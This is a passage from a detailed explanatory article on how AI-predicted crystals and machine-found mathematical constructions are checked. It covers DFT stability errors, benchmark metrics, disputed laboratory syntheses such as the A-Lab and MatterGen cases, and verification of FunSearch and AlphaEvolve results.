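An error of 50 meV per atom (a meV is a thousandth of an eV) is enough to change whether A₃B is classed as stable. If its true energy were −0.26 eV per atom instead of −0.20, the compound would lie 10 meV below the line and count as a discovery. An error in the energy of AB has half the effect, because the height of the line at A₃B is half the energy of AB.

A crystal on the known hull can also end up above it when a new competitor is discovered. Suppose A₃B is on the hull at −0.27, and then A₂B is found at −0.40. The line from A to A₂B passes through −0.30 at the composition of A₃B, so A₃B is now 30 meV above the hull, although its own energy has not changed. This happens often, and GNoME's crystals displaced at least 5,000 entries that earlier databases had counted as stable. *Space Group Conditional Flow Matching* (2025), which describes a crystal-generating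 model, acknowledges that the known hull may not contain any point of the true one. Undiscovered competitors can only lower the hull, so they make today's candidates look more stable than they are.

### GNoME's loop

Running DFT on every conceivable crystal would take far too long. Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions*, report that DFT already takes up to 45% of the computing time on ARCHER2, a British national supercomputer. GNoME uses neural networks to choose which candidates are worth calculating. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, describe a loop with four steps:

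1. **Generate.** The software takes known crystals and swaps some or all of the atoms of one element for those of another. This produced more than a billion candidates over the project. A second route starts from a chemical formula alone.
2. **Filter.** Ten networks predict the energy of each candidate, and the software takes the median. The networks learned from relaxed crystals but must judge unrelaxed ones, so the software tries each candidate at 20 volumes, from 80% to 120% of the starting value, and keeps the lowest energy. Candidates predicted to lie within 50 meV per atom of stability go forward.
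3. **Calculate.** DFT relaxes the most promising structure for each composition and gives its energy. Formulas from the second route have no structure yet, so each gets 100 random ones.
4. **Retrain.** The new DFT energies become training data, and the stable crystals become starting points for more substitutions.

The first networks, trained on about 69,000 crystals from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated materials, had an average error of 21 meV per atom. After six rounds, the average error was 11 meV per atom. The hit rate, the share of candidates sent to DFT that turned out to be stable, rose from under 6% to over 80%. For the route that starts from a formula, it rose from under 3% to 33%.

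These hit rates measure agreement with DFT, not with experiment. GNoME's published list contains only candidates that passed the DFT calculation, so the 80% hit rate does not mean that a fifth of the published crystals are unstable. A high hit rate means that little computing time went to candidates that failed. The quality of the list depends on the accuracy of DFT and on the hull used for comparison. The hit rate uses the Materials Project's hull, which is a much easier test than the final hull that includes GNoME's own crystals.

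### How large DFT's errors are

DFT would give exact energies if physicists knew the exact formula for one term, which describes how electrons influence each other beyond simple electrical repulsion. Because they don't, they use approximations called functionals. Most large databases rely on a functional called PBE, which is fast and reasonably accurate.

*The Open Quantum Materials Database (OQMD)* compares the calculated formation energies in another public database with 1,670 measured ones and finds an average difference of 96 meV per atom. That is nearly twice the 50 meV that would have changed whether A₃B was judged stable, and almost nine times the final error of GNoME's networks. The networks' 11 meV error therefore shows that they closely reproduce DFT results, but it is little evidence of how well they predict the energies of real crystals.

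The 96 meV figure probably overstates the risk of misjudging stability. Some of the difference comes from the experiments, which do not always agree with each other. Formation energy also compares a compound with its pure elements, whereas stability usually depends on a comparison with similar compounds. An oxide of two metals, for instance, mostly competes with simpler oxides. DFT tends to make similar errors on all of them, so the errors partly cancel.

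Database teams also correct known systematic errors, such as those for compounds containing oxygen. This is still normal practice. For example, *Physics-Guided Crystal Structure Elucidation from Powder X-Ray Diffraction* (2026) applies the Materials Project's 2020 corrections before building the hull. The comparison is meaningful only if the same corrections are applied to the candidate and all its competitors.

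Merchant and colleagues checked their results with r²SCAN, a functional that is more accurate than PBE but takes about five times as long. Of the stable crystals with two or three elements, 84% stayed stable, compared with 90% of the Materials Project's own entries. Of the four-element crystals they tested, 86.8% stayed stable. If those rates hold for the whole list, 50,000 to 60,000 of the 381,000 crystals would not be stable under r²SCAN. The true number may be higher, because this check can't detect errors that both functionals share.

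### What the calculation leaves out

The hull describes materials at absolute zero. At a temperature *T*, nature minimizes the free energy

*F* = *E* − *TS*,

where *E* is the energy and *S* is the entropy, which is larger when the atoms can be arranged in more ways. Suppose two elements share a set of sites at random in equal amounts. Each site then contributes an entropy of *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000 kelvin, a moderate furnace temperature, this lowers the free energy by

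0.086 eV × 0.69 = 0.06 eV per site.

If half of the atoms sit on such sites, the disordered crystal is more stable by 30 meV per atom than one in which the two elements occupy separate, regular positions, which is enough to change whether many crystals are judged stable. But a standard DFT calculation describes a small repeating block in which every atom has a fixed element and position, so it can only predict the ordered version. Riebesell and colleagues warn that the real material may be disordered, and a chemist has to make and measure it to find out.

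The calculation also omits vibrations. Relaxation stops where the forces on the atoms are zero, which can be at an energy minimum or at a saddle point, where at least one displacement lowers the energy. An atom of mass *m* held in place by a spring of stiffness *K* vibrates with a frequency proportional to √(*K*/*m*). At a saddle point, *K* is negative for that displacement, so the frequency is imaginary, and a real crystal would shift into a different structure. A calculation on a small block can miss this instability, because some of these motions shift neighbouring blocks in opposite directions.

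Calculating the vibrations with DFT usually takes too much computation for a bulk search. *EPIC* (2026), a preprint, uses a machine-learned model that needs less computation on 10,966 candidate crystals. In the largest group, 9,166 metals and compounds of metals, 37.0% were robustly stable against vibrations, 37.9% were marginal and 25.1% were unstable. The unstable share is large, though the model's own errors presumably account for some of it.

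The hull also does not account for how fast crystals form or change. Diamond lasts because its atoms cannot easily rearrange, and a crystal on the hull may never form because a competing crystal forms first. Merchant and colleagues count about 20,000 computationally stable structures among the 200,000 entries in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, the main archive of crystals that people have made and measured. Repeated entries explain part of that gap, but chemists have also made many crystals that a strict hull test would reject. This is one reason searches often keep candidates up to 100 meV above the hull. Even an accurate DFT energy does not specify which ingredients to mix or how hot to make the furnace.

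### Testing the models that replace DFT

Many groups now train models to predict stability before anyone runs DFT. Riebesell and colleagues built a public test for these models, Matbench Discovery. Under the original rules, a model could train on about 154,000 crystals from the Materials Project. The test set contains 215,488 other crystals, which an earlier project had made by swapping elements in known structures. The model receives each crystal's unrelaxed structure and predicts how far above or below the hull DFT calculations would place the relaxed crystal. About 15% of the test crystals are stable, which here means on or below the Materials Project hull.

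A model's average energy error is a poor guide to how well it identifies stable crystals. A 10 meV error can make a crystal 5 meV above the hull appear stable, while a 100 meV error doesn't change the classification of one 400 meV above it. Many of the crystals are close to the hull. Riebesell and colleagues use the term "triangle of peril" for the region where a model's average error exceeds the distance to the hull. In one case, a change to the training data cut a model's average error from 138 to 113 meV per atom but made the model slightly worse at identifying stable crystals.

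Simple accuracy is misleading too, since a model that called every crystal unstable would be right 85% of the time. The benchmark therefore uses precision (the share of crystals called stable that are stable) and recall (the share of stable crystals that the model finds). It combines them as

*F*1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision divided by the 15% base rate gives the discovery acceleration factor, which is how many times better the model does than picking at random. It cannot exceed about 6.5. These are the figures for some of the Matbench Discovery entries in November 2026:

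| Model | Added | Average error (meV per atom) | Precision | *F*1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3GNet | September 2022 | 75 | 44% | 0.569 |
| MACE-MP-0 | July 2023 | 57 | 58% | 0.669 |
| NequIP-GNoME, trained on GNoME's data | February 2024 | 35 | 84% | 0.829 |
| eSEN-30M-MP | March 2025 | 33 | 80% | 0.831 |
| eSEN-30M-OAM | March 2025 | 18 | 93% | 0.925 |
| DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT | October 2026 | 17 | 93% | 0.935 |

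All six are machine-learned interatomic potentials, which predict forces as well as energies and so can relax a crystal themselves. The two eSEN entries show how much the training data matter. The first was trained only on Materials Project data, and the second also on much larger collections of DFT calculations.

The last model in the table led the overall ranking, which gives half its weight to *F*1 and most of the rest to vibrations and heat conduction. The lead changes often. In February 2026, EPFL's *A New Reference Model for Machine-Learning–Driven Materials Discovery* announced that the university's PET-OAM-XL had taken first place, but by November the model was eighth. Yet the best *F*1 has risen by only about 0.01 since March 2025, so the benchmark has little room left to separate the best models. The test crystals are also no longer new, since 99.4% of them have a structural counterpart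 in Alexandria, a large database that supplied training data for the newest models (Kang, Sun and colleagues, *CrystalJev*, 2026).

A precision of 93% also depends on the base rate. According to an earlier copy of the leaderboard, eSEN-30M-OAM recognizes 92.3% of the stable crystals and 98.7% of the unstable ones. If only 5.7% of the candidates were stable, as in a fresh collection that Kang and colleagues made, the same rates would give a precision of

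0.923 × 0.057 / (0.923 × 0.057 + 0.013 × 0.943) = 81%.

That is still very good for deciding what to calculate next. A team that runs DFT on everything the model flags will catch most of the mistakes that matter, because the model only has to predict the DFT result.

### Confidence scores for individual crystals

AlphaFold gives every residue a confidence score, called pLDDT, but crystal predictions have no equally established score. The nearest common substitute is the disagreement within an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same task. GNoME estimates uncertainty from the spread of the middle half of its ten predictions. Ten energies within 5 meV of each other are more reassuring than ten that range over 100 meV. But networks trained on the same data can all produce the same wrong answer, and the spread alone does not give the probability that a crystal is stable.

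Kang and colleagues estimated that chance using the published predictions of 65 models on Matbench Discovery. They used a random 5% of the test crystals to convert each predicted hull distance into a probability, much as Pejaver and colleagues did for variant scores. Among crystals predicted to lie within 5 meV of the hull, only 19% to 46% were stable, depending on the model, even for potentials trained on the Materials Project's data.

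The cause is a difference in numbers. There are 1.6 times as many test crystals in the 25 meV above the hull as in the 25 meV below it, so random errors carry more unstable crystals down across the line than stable ones up. If a model's errors follow a bell curve with no overall bias and a spread *s*, then

chance of being stable = Φ(−(*t* + *κs*²)/*s*),

where *t* is the predicted distance above the hull, *κ* describes how quickly crystals become more common with rising energy, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The ratio of 1.6 corresponds to *κ* = 0.019 per meV. For a model with a spread of 30 meV, a crystal predicted to lie exactly on the hull has only about a 29% chance of being stable. For an even chance, its prediction must be about 17 meV below the hull.

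With a probability, a chemist can choose a threshold that suits the purpose. If an attempt costs a fraction *c* of what a success is worth, she should try every candidate whose chance of success is at least *c*, which might be 0.05 for a quick calculation and 0.7 for a difficult synthesis. Probabilities also help her decide which candidates need further calculation. More calculation will not change her decision about the most promising candidates if she would try them anyway, yet screening campaigns usually start with those. In one of Kang and colleagues' tests, there was time to relax only a tenth of the candidates. Starting with the most probable ones gave at most 4% of the benefit of relaxing every candidate, while starting with those nearest the threshold gave more than 75%.

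Kang and colleagues then tested their method on new crystals, registering most of the forecasts before running DFT. They generated 8,000 candidates by swapping elements and ran DFT on a random 2,000, of which 1,984 gave usable results. Of these, 113 (5.7%) were stable, whereas the forecasts from eight different potentials ranged from 6.6% to 7.9%. The potentials still ranked the candidates well, but their probabilities were too high because the new crystals differed from the ones used for calibration. Recalibrating on 595 of the new results removed the bias, leaving errors of at most 0.9 percentage points on the rest. A team with a new batch of candidates would do well to run DFT on a few hundred at random before trusting the probabilities for the others.

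For the 100 candidates that one potential, ORB-v3, ranked highest, the forecast was 99.9 stable crystals, and DFT found 98 using the Materials Project hull. When Kang and colleagues added the competing crystals from Alexandria, only 52 of the 98 were still stable. Calibration cannot prevent this, because each probability is for stability against a particular hull, and a more complete hull is a stricter test.

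These probabilities also say nothing about DFT's own errors, whereas researchers calibrated pLDDT against experimental structures. Kellner, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Errors that matter*, tried to bring experiments in. They trained five potentials, each to imitate a different version of DFT, and combined the predictions as a weighted sum:

*y* = *w*₁*y*₁ + *w*₂*y*₂ + … + *w*₅*y*₅,

where the weights add up to 1. They did not settle on a single set of weights. They fitted a range of weights so that the resulting spread in *y* matched the actual differences from measured values for 222 molecules and 44 solids. For a new material, the spread serves as an error bar that includes the error of DFT as well as that of the potential.

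In tests on the density and structure of 21 liquids, the spread was a useful guide to the real error. But Kellner and colleagues did not calibrate it on distances from the hull, and 44 simple solids are a small sample for judging hundreds of thousands of unfamiliar compounds. Also, if all five versions of DFT make the same mistake about a crystal, every set of weights gives the same answer and the error bar shrinks to zero. This is still the right kind of error bar for a chemist, who needs to know how far a prediction may be from a measurement.

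### Predicting whether a crystal can be made

Another approach is to train a classifier to recognize crystals that chemists can make, without calculating their energy. *Energy Underprediction from Symmetry in Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) cites two such synthesizability classifiers from 2023, both trained on databases of known materials. In principle, they could pick up patterns that the hull misses, because many known materials are not on it.

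Counterexamples are hard to find because chemists publish the crystals they make and rarely record failed attempts. Developers can label hypothetical crystals as impossible to make, just as Google DeepMind labelled unobserved variants as harmful when it trained AlphaMissense. Some of these labels will be wrong. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 known crystals and 1,000 hypothetical ones, 200 of which chemists could in fact make. A perfect classifier would accept 1,200 crystals, and the test would count 200 of them as false positives.

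The same gap prevents researchers from calibrating the scores properly, because they would need the results of a few hundred attempts to make crystals with similar scores, including the failures. Until such records exist, a low score may mean only that a crystal is unlike those chemists have already chosen to make.

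## Laboratory tests of predicted crystals

Chemists have tried to make only a tiny fraction of the crystals in the large catalogues, so developers cite small sets of successes as support for the rest. These successes are weaker evidence than they look because the crystals were not chosen at random, and because it is often hard to tell whether the resulting powder is the predicted crystal or a related, disordered one that chemists already knew.

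### GNoME's 736 matches

GNoME's search started from March 2021 copies of public databases. While the project ran, other chemists kept making crystals and publishing their structures. Merchant and colleagues compared GNoME's predictions with the experimental structures in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD) and found 736 matches. Because other chemists made these crystals independently, the matches are good evidence that some of its predictions are right.

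The 736 crystals are very weak evidence of what share of GNoME's predictions is right. They make up about 0.2% of the 381,000 on its final list, and chemists chose which ones to make, presumably favouring compounds that looked easy to make or useful. The ICSD also records only successes, and nobody knows how many of GNoME's crystals chemists tried to make. If they made 736 out of 800 attempted, the catalogue would be excellent, but if they attempted 50,000, it would be poor.

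Merchant and colleagues also compare GNoME's predictions with the Materials Project. Of the 3,182 compositions added to that database after March 2021, GNoME had also proposed 2,202 (69%), and the structures agreed for 91% of those. This comparison measures the share of other people's crystals that GNoME finds, so a catalogue of every conceivable crystal would score 100%. A match does not show that anyone can make the crystal, because the Materials Project includes crystals that exist only as calculations.

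Chemists could try to make a random sample of the crystals on the list to estimate what share of the whole list they could make. If they tried 100 and made 30, they could probably make between 21% and 40% of the whole list by the same methods. Nobody seems to have done this for GNoME.

### Why powder diffraction can miss disorder

Laboratories usually grind a new crystal to a powder before measuring its X-ray reflections. In a procedure called Rietveld refinement, software then adjusts details of the proposed structure, such as the atomic positions, until the pattern calculated from it fits the measured one as closely as possible. But a good fit is not always enough to tell an ordered crystal from a disordered one.

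Take a simple crystal built from cubes, with element A at the corners of each cube and element B at the centre. In some reflections the waves from A and B reinforce each other, and in others they partly cancel. The strengths are roughly proportional to

(*f*ₐ + *f*ᵦ)² for the first kind and (*f*ₐ − *f*ᵦ)² for the second,

where *f* is how strongly each element scatters X-rays, which depends mainly on its number of electrons. If A and B share all the sites at random, every site scatters like an average of the two elements, and the weaker reflections disappear. Those reflections are the evidence for order.

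With magnesium (12 electrons) and nickel (28), the weaker reflections are (16/40)² = 16% as strong as the others, so they are easy to see. With tin (50) and antimony (51), they are only (1/101)², or about 0.01%, as strong and would be lost in the noise. An ordinary powder pattern therefore can't show a chemist whether a tin–antimony compound she has made is ordered. If a disordered version is already known, the sensible conclusion is that she has made that version again, unless some other measurement shows the ordering.

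### The A-Lab dispute

The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) describe in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. Robots weigh and mix powders, heat them and measure their diffraction patterns. Machine-learning models propose recipes based on published ones and identify the products. If the target makes up less than half of the product, the software suggests another recipe. The paper originally reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

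The targets came from the Materials Project and were on the hull or within 10 meV per atom of it. The team cross-checked them against Google DeepMind's data and kept only compounds that should be stable in air. Because the targets were selected this way, even a perfect result would have been poor evidence about GNoME's catalogue as a whole.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reanalysed the diffraction patterns and concluded that none of the compounds was new. They found at least one problem in the analysis of 35 of the 36 products that the A-Lab had classed as full successes:

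| Problem | Products affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits too poorly to identify the product | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit is not the predicted one | 8 |
| No evidence of the predicted ordering, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| Correctly identified, but already reported | 3 |

Mg₃NiO₄ shows how they reached these judgements. The predicted crystal has magnesium and nickel on separate sites, which would produce a reflection at about 21°, but the measured pattern has none there. The size of the repeating cube points the same way. It is 4.214 Å in magnesium oxide, 4.172 Å in nickel oxide and 4.203 Å in the A-Lab's product. In a random mixture of the two oxides, the size changes roughly in proportion to the composition, so the share of nickel should be

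(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) = 26%,

very close to the 25% in Mg₃NiO₄. The A-Lab had most likely made a mixture that chemists had studied for years.

Five oxides of lead and antimony were harder to judge. For one of them, Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, the predicted ordered crystal and a known disordered one have almost identical calculated diffraction patterns. Chemists reported disordered versions of all five in the 1980s. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they don't claim that their fits are definitive. But anyone who claims that these compounds are ordered has to show it.

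Szymanski and colleagues replied in an *Author Correction*, which Nature had published by January 2026. They write that they meant "new" to describe materials new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The correction also changes "novel" in the title to "inorganic". They dropped one compound that the training data had included by mistake, then refitted all the patterns by hand. This confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes and left four inconclusive. The official result is now 36 of 57 targets, or 63%. Reviewers checked the new analysis.

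The corrected paper counts a target as made if either the ordered or a partly disordered version forms. Under that definition, most of Leeman and colleagues' objections no longer apply to the success rate, but the result is no longer evidence that the A-Lab discovered anything. The two groups still disagree about how good the fits are. Szymanski and colleagues say they could fit the diffraction pattern for each of the 36 compounds satisfactorily only by including the target.

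The corrected paper also reports that only 30% of the 353 recipes produced their target, so a single failed attempt is weak evidence that a material cannot be made. Slow reactions hindered 11 of the 17 targets that the A-Lab never obtained. For three others, the calculated stability was probably wrong. Attempts to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆, for example, kept producing LaMnO₃, a common compound that DFT wrongly places 120 meV per atom above the hull. Szymanski and colleagues saw no clear relationship between calculated stability and success among the targets, which were all on or near the hull.

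*Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* describes a program that found a close geometric match in the ICSD for each of 43 A-Lab products within a few seconds. A match can involve different elements, so it does not prove that a compound is already known, but a chemist can use it to identify which known structure to rule out first.

### MatterGen and TaCr₂O₆

MatterGen is a Microsoft model that generates crystals with properties the user specifies. To demonstrate it, its developers, Zeni and colleagues, chose one of its predictions, TaCr₂O₆, and had it made from chromium metal and tantalum oxide. Tantalum and chromium occupied separate sites in the predicted structure but were mixed at random in the product. The developers' 2025 paper described the product as a disordered version of the predicted compound.

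Juelsholt (2026) argues in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that the product was a known compound. Chemists first reported TaCrO₄ in 1971, and others published its structure in 1972. In this compound, equal amounts of tantalum and chromium share the same sites. The product's structure and the 1972 structure look different, but rotating one by 90° makes them identical to within experimental error. The 1972 structure was in the reference collection that the developers used to check whether MatterGen's predictions were new. Three ordered versions of TaCrO₄ were also in the model's training data.

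MatterGen's workflow missed this match, although *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials*, a 2026 review, notes that the workflow tried to match ordered predictions to known disordered structures. Juelsholt blames the many equivalent ways of drawing the same crystal, which can lead software to treat similar structures as different. The compositions also differ, since the prediction has two chromium atoms for each tantalum atom and TaCrO₄ has one.

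That difference would matter if the sample had the predicted composition, but it probably did not. Juelsholt refitted the developers' diffraction data and found tantalum on 43% of the metal sites, compared with 33% in the prediction and 50% in the known compound. He also found that about 10% of the sample by weight was leftover chromium oxide. The developers had found only 2%, using a model in which the atoms did not vibrate, which is physically impossible. Juelsholt's fit needed a correction that depends on instrument details the developers had not described, and he accepts that his composition could be wrong too.

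The claim that the compound was not novel does not depend on the exact figure, because tantalum and chromium form a continuous series of such oxides that includes both compositions. A new point in a known series can still be valuable if it has better properties. Zeni and colleagues had asked for a material that is hard to compress, but they measured a bulk modulus (resistance to compression) of 169 gigapascals, lower than the old compound's 181.

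Juelsholt did not contact the developers before publishing, and they appear not to have replied publicly. He credits them with releasing their data and acknowledging the problem of disorder. He also looked through MatterGen's other public predictions and found no more known compounds, except some iron oxides that the developers had already described as probably disordered. MatterGen's novelty check can therefore fail, but one crystal is not enough to estimate how often it does.

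### An expert reading of GNoME's list

Experts can judge some predictions without making the crystals. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, read the first 250 entries in one of GNoME's public listings and ran statistics on the full list of 384,870. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once novel, credible and useful.

Some of the problem compounds are easy to filter out. The list includes 18,138 compounds (4.7%) that contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in minute amounts. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of the longest-lived form of actinium. Another 23,529 entries contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium.

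The ordering of similar metals is a harder problem. In the predicted crystal TbSmSeO₂, terbium and samarium occupy separate sites, although they carry the same charge and differ in size by only about 4%. Cheetham and Seshadri think the two metals would almost certainly mix across these sites. TbSmSeO₂ would then have the same structure as the known compound La₂SeO₂.

Separating similar metals also makes a crystal less symmetrical, and this is visible across GNoME's whole list. Its four most common symmetry types, which account for about 34% of its structures, all lack a centre of symmetry. Of the 24 most common types in the ICSD, only one lacks a centre, and it accounts for about 1% of the structures. Some real crystals become less symmetrical at low temperature, but Cheetham and Seshadri saw no sign of this in the entries they examined.

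They also picked ten entries at random and found a known structure type for every one. The sample is tiny, but because it is random, it suggests with 95% confidence that at least 74% of the list have known structure types. Merchant and colleagues, by contrast, count more than 45,500 new structure types in GNoME's results. Part of the difference may be that software classifies an artificially ordered version of a familiar structure as a new type.

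Google DeepMind replied, "We stand by all claims", according to 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'* The company added that others had made hundreds of the predicted materials, and that putting new elements into known structures was part of GNoME's design. The second point is fair, since chemists rarely find a new structure type, and a known structure with new elements can still be useful. But it does not address the objection about metals that would mix. Cheetham and Seshadri think that most of the overall compositions are credible and that the list must contain some novel compounds.

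*The Crystal Isometry Principle has made transparent the black boxes* (Widdowson and Kurlin, 2024) cites a review that found thousands of near-duplicates and more than 1,000 pairs of identical files in GNoME's list.

### How many predicted crystals would be disordered

*Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions*, a 2026 study, calls these predictions "ordered children" of "disordered parents" and argues that leaving the parents out of the reference data inflates discovery rates. Existing estimates of this inflation cover only subsets of catalogues.

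The highest figure, 70%, is for crystals that could be disordered. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery*, published in 2025, used a model to select GNoME crystals that chemists could probably make. Among the 55,619 selected crystals with four elements, 81% contained three or more metals, compared with 23% of the four-element crystals that chemists have already made. In 39,067 of the 55,619 (70%), at least two metals had radii within 15% of each other, so they could mix on the same sites. Many such pairs still occupy separate sites, so the share that would be disordered is probably lower.

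Leeman and colleagues' figure of two thirds is closer to a measurement because it comes from real products, but there were only 36 of them, mostly oxides and phosphates.

### Campaigns that report their failures

Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 predicted three-element compounds and published every outcome in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*. The targets came from three public databases and were all on or very close to the hull in at least one of them. The team melted the elements together with an electric arc, heated some samples at 1,000 °C for another week, and compared the diffraction patterns with ordered and disordered models.

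| Outcome | Number of targets |
|---|---|
| Predicted ordered structure | 6 |
| A different ordered structure with the same composition | 2 |
| Disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another disordered mixture | 1 |
| Several other compounds instead | 11 |
| Product not identified, but not the predicted structure | 4 |

Of the 18 targets that formed either an ordered structure or a disordered version of the predicted one, 10 (56%) were disordered. Only three of the six successes, GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si, were clearly new. Two others turned out to be in the literature already, although the team had used the databases' labels to screen out known compounds. The sixth, YAl₃Cu₂, has a new composition but a structure already known for the same three elements. If only new compounds with the predicted structure are counted, the success rate was 3 in 34, or 9%.

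Earlier campaigns had very different results. Di Gianluca and colleagues list several, and the table adds theirs and the A-Lab's:

| Targets | Number attempted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three-element compounds with 18 valence electrons | 16 | 15 formed as predicted, all new |
| Sulfides and selenides | 15 | None formed |
| Oxides in six systems of three elements | 6 systems | New compounds in one system, but not the predicted ones |
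| Compounds from a public database | 16 | 7 formed, of which 6 had apparently been reported before |
| A-Lab | 57 | 36 formed, counting disordered versions |
| Arc-melted compounds | 34 | 3 formed as predicted and were new |

The groups defined success differently, but that can't explain a gap as large as the one between 15 out of 16 and 0 out of 15. Those two groups also both calculated their own hulls instead of relying on a public database. Di Gianluca and colleagues suggest that the successful group did well because it chose a family of compounds that chemists already understand. A high success rate in one chemical family is therefore little reason to expect the same in another.

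The failures also suggest how to choose better targets. In one of the databases, nine of the ten targets that came out disordered had energies within 12 meV per atom of the hull formed by competing compositions. Disorder can easily outweigh a margin that small at furnace temperatures. The three new compounds had larger predicted margins, of 16 to 42 meV per atom. But databases can disagree badly about these margins. For Ti₂Pt₈Ge, one database lists the predicted structure at 45 meV per atom below the competing hull, and another lists it at 103 meV above.

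A model that estimates the probability of disorder from the chemical formula alone was more useful. It gave 17 of the 34 targets a probability of 0.20 or less, and those 17 included all eight ordered crystals. Skipping the rest would have halved the number of targets without losing any ordered crystals. However, the sample is small and the team had used the same model to choose some of the targets, so the model needs testing on a new set.

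The other nine low-probability targets broke up into different compounds, so even after filtering, a target had only about a 50% chance of forming an ordered crystal. Some of the nine might still form by a slower method, since arc melting is quick and cheap but does not suit every compound.

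## Checking mathematical constructions and testing conjectures

A mathematician can often check a machine's construction in seconds, whereas a chemist can spend weeks on a predicted crystal and still be unsure whether she has made it. The check doesn't depend on how the machine found the construction or how many wrong answers it produced first. A conjecture about infinitely many cases, such as Nesterov's, is much harder to settle because no number of successful tests can prove it.

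### FunSearch's cap sets

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind program, pairs a language model that writes code with a routine that scores the result. Its best-known constructions are cap sets. A cap set is a collection of lists of *n* digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to all zeros. The lists are added position by position, and each sum is replaced by its remainder after division by 3. For *n* = 2, the largest cap set has four members, for example 00, 01, 10 and 11. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues report in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* that mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to *n* = 6.

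People wrote most of the program that builds the sets. The program adds lists one at a time, always taking the highest-priority list that does not complete a forbidden triple. The language model writes only the short function that assigns the priorities. The scoring routine checks the finished set and returns its size, or no score if the set contains a forbidden triple. FunSearch feeds high-scoring functions back to the model and asks for better ones. The published results took about a million samples.

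For *n* = 8, this produced a cap set with 512 members; the previous record was 496. To check it, a computer takes each of the 130,816 pairs of members, works out the only list that would bring the pair's sum to zero, and looks for that list in the set. Every digit is a whole number, so there is no rounding error.

A short proof, rather than a computation, extends this result to infinitely many values of *n*. Joining every list in one cap set to every list in another gives a cap set of longer lists, so for *n* = 8*k* there is one with at least 512^*k* members. The maximum size therefore grows by a factor of at least 512^(1/8), or about 2.18, per extra digit. FunSearch also found a different construction that raised the best known lower bound on this growth rate from 2.2180 to 2.2184. A theorem shows that the rate is at most 2.756, so the true value could be much higher than the lower bound.

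### Removing rounding error

AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, can rewrite hundreds of lines of code at a time. It usually evolves programs that search for an object within a fixed time, and scores each program by the best object it finds. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) note that these search programs can be hard to interpret, but the objects they find are still well defined and can be studied.

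Rounding error matters when an object has continuous coordinates. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the best known arrangement from 592 to 593 spheres. Its scoring routine added up the overlaps between all pairs of spheres, so an arrangement with no overlaps would score zero. With decimal arithmetic the total is rarely exactly zero, so Georgiev and colleagues looked for a total below about 10⁻²⁰, small enough to prove that an exact arrangement exists.

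One way to prove that the spheres don't overlap is to scale up the coordinates of their centres, round them to integers, and check that every two points are at least as far apart as the farthest point is from the origin. In the triangle formed by the origin and any two of the points, the side between the points is then at least as long as the other two, so the angle at the origin is at least 60°. This is the condition for two spheres in those directions not to overlap. Squared distances between integer points are integers, so a computer can check all 175,528 pairs exactly.

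Some results in the study have not been through this step. A spherical design is a set of points on a sphere chosen so that every polynomial up to a given degree has the same average over the points as over the whole sphere. AlphaEvolve found several apparent designs with fewer points than the best known, including one with 198 points for degree 19. Georgiev and colleagues accepted any set with an error below 10⁻⁸. They describe the results as high-precision candidates and leave it to future work to prove that an exact design lies near each one.

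In 2025 AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. In the new method, each multiplication combines a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix with a weighted sum from the second, and each entry of the answer is a weighted sum of the 48 products. The method is correct if the unwanted terms cancel, which gives one equation for each choice of an entry from the first matrix, one from the second and one from the answer:

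16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations.

In 64 of the equations the weights must combine to 1, and in the rest to 0. If the weights are exact numbers such as ½, a computer can check every equation without rounding. The equations involve only the weights, so this finite check covers all possible matrices.

Checking AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method does not show that 48 is the minimum, or even that the number is new. Shmuel Winograd published a 48-multiplication method in 1968. His method requires *ab* to equal *ba*, so it does not work on large matrices cut into blocks, while AlphaEvolve's does. A mathematician has to know the literature to see what the new method adds.

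### AlphaEvolve on 67 problems

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, most of which ask for an object with the largest or smallest possible value of some quantity. By Quanta Magazine's count, it improved on the best known result in 23 and matched it in 36, leaving eight where it fell short. Terence Tao, who worked on the study, warns that AI successes in mathematics sit in "a big sea of unreported failures". Failed searches do not weaken a checked construction, such as the arrangement of 593 spheres, but they matter to anyone deciding whether a search is worth running.

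An improved result is often not the best possible. One problem is to write *N*! (the product of all whole numbers up to *N*) as a product of *N* factors, with the smallest factor as large as possible. Georgiev and colleagues list 20 values of *N* for which AlphaEvolve beat an existing program. An exact method later found the optimum for all 20, and AlphaEvolve had reached it in 10. For *N* = 460, the smallest factor was 135 with that program and 138 with AlphaEvolve, while the optimum is 141.

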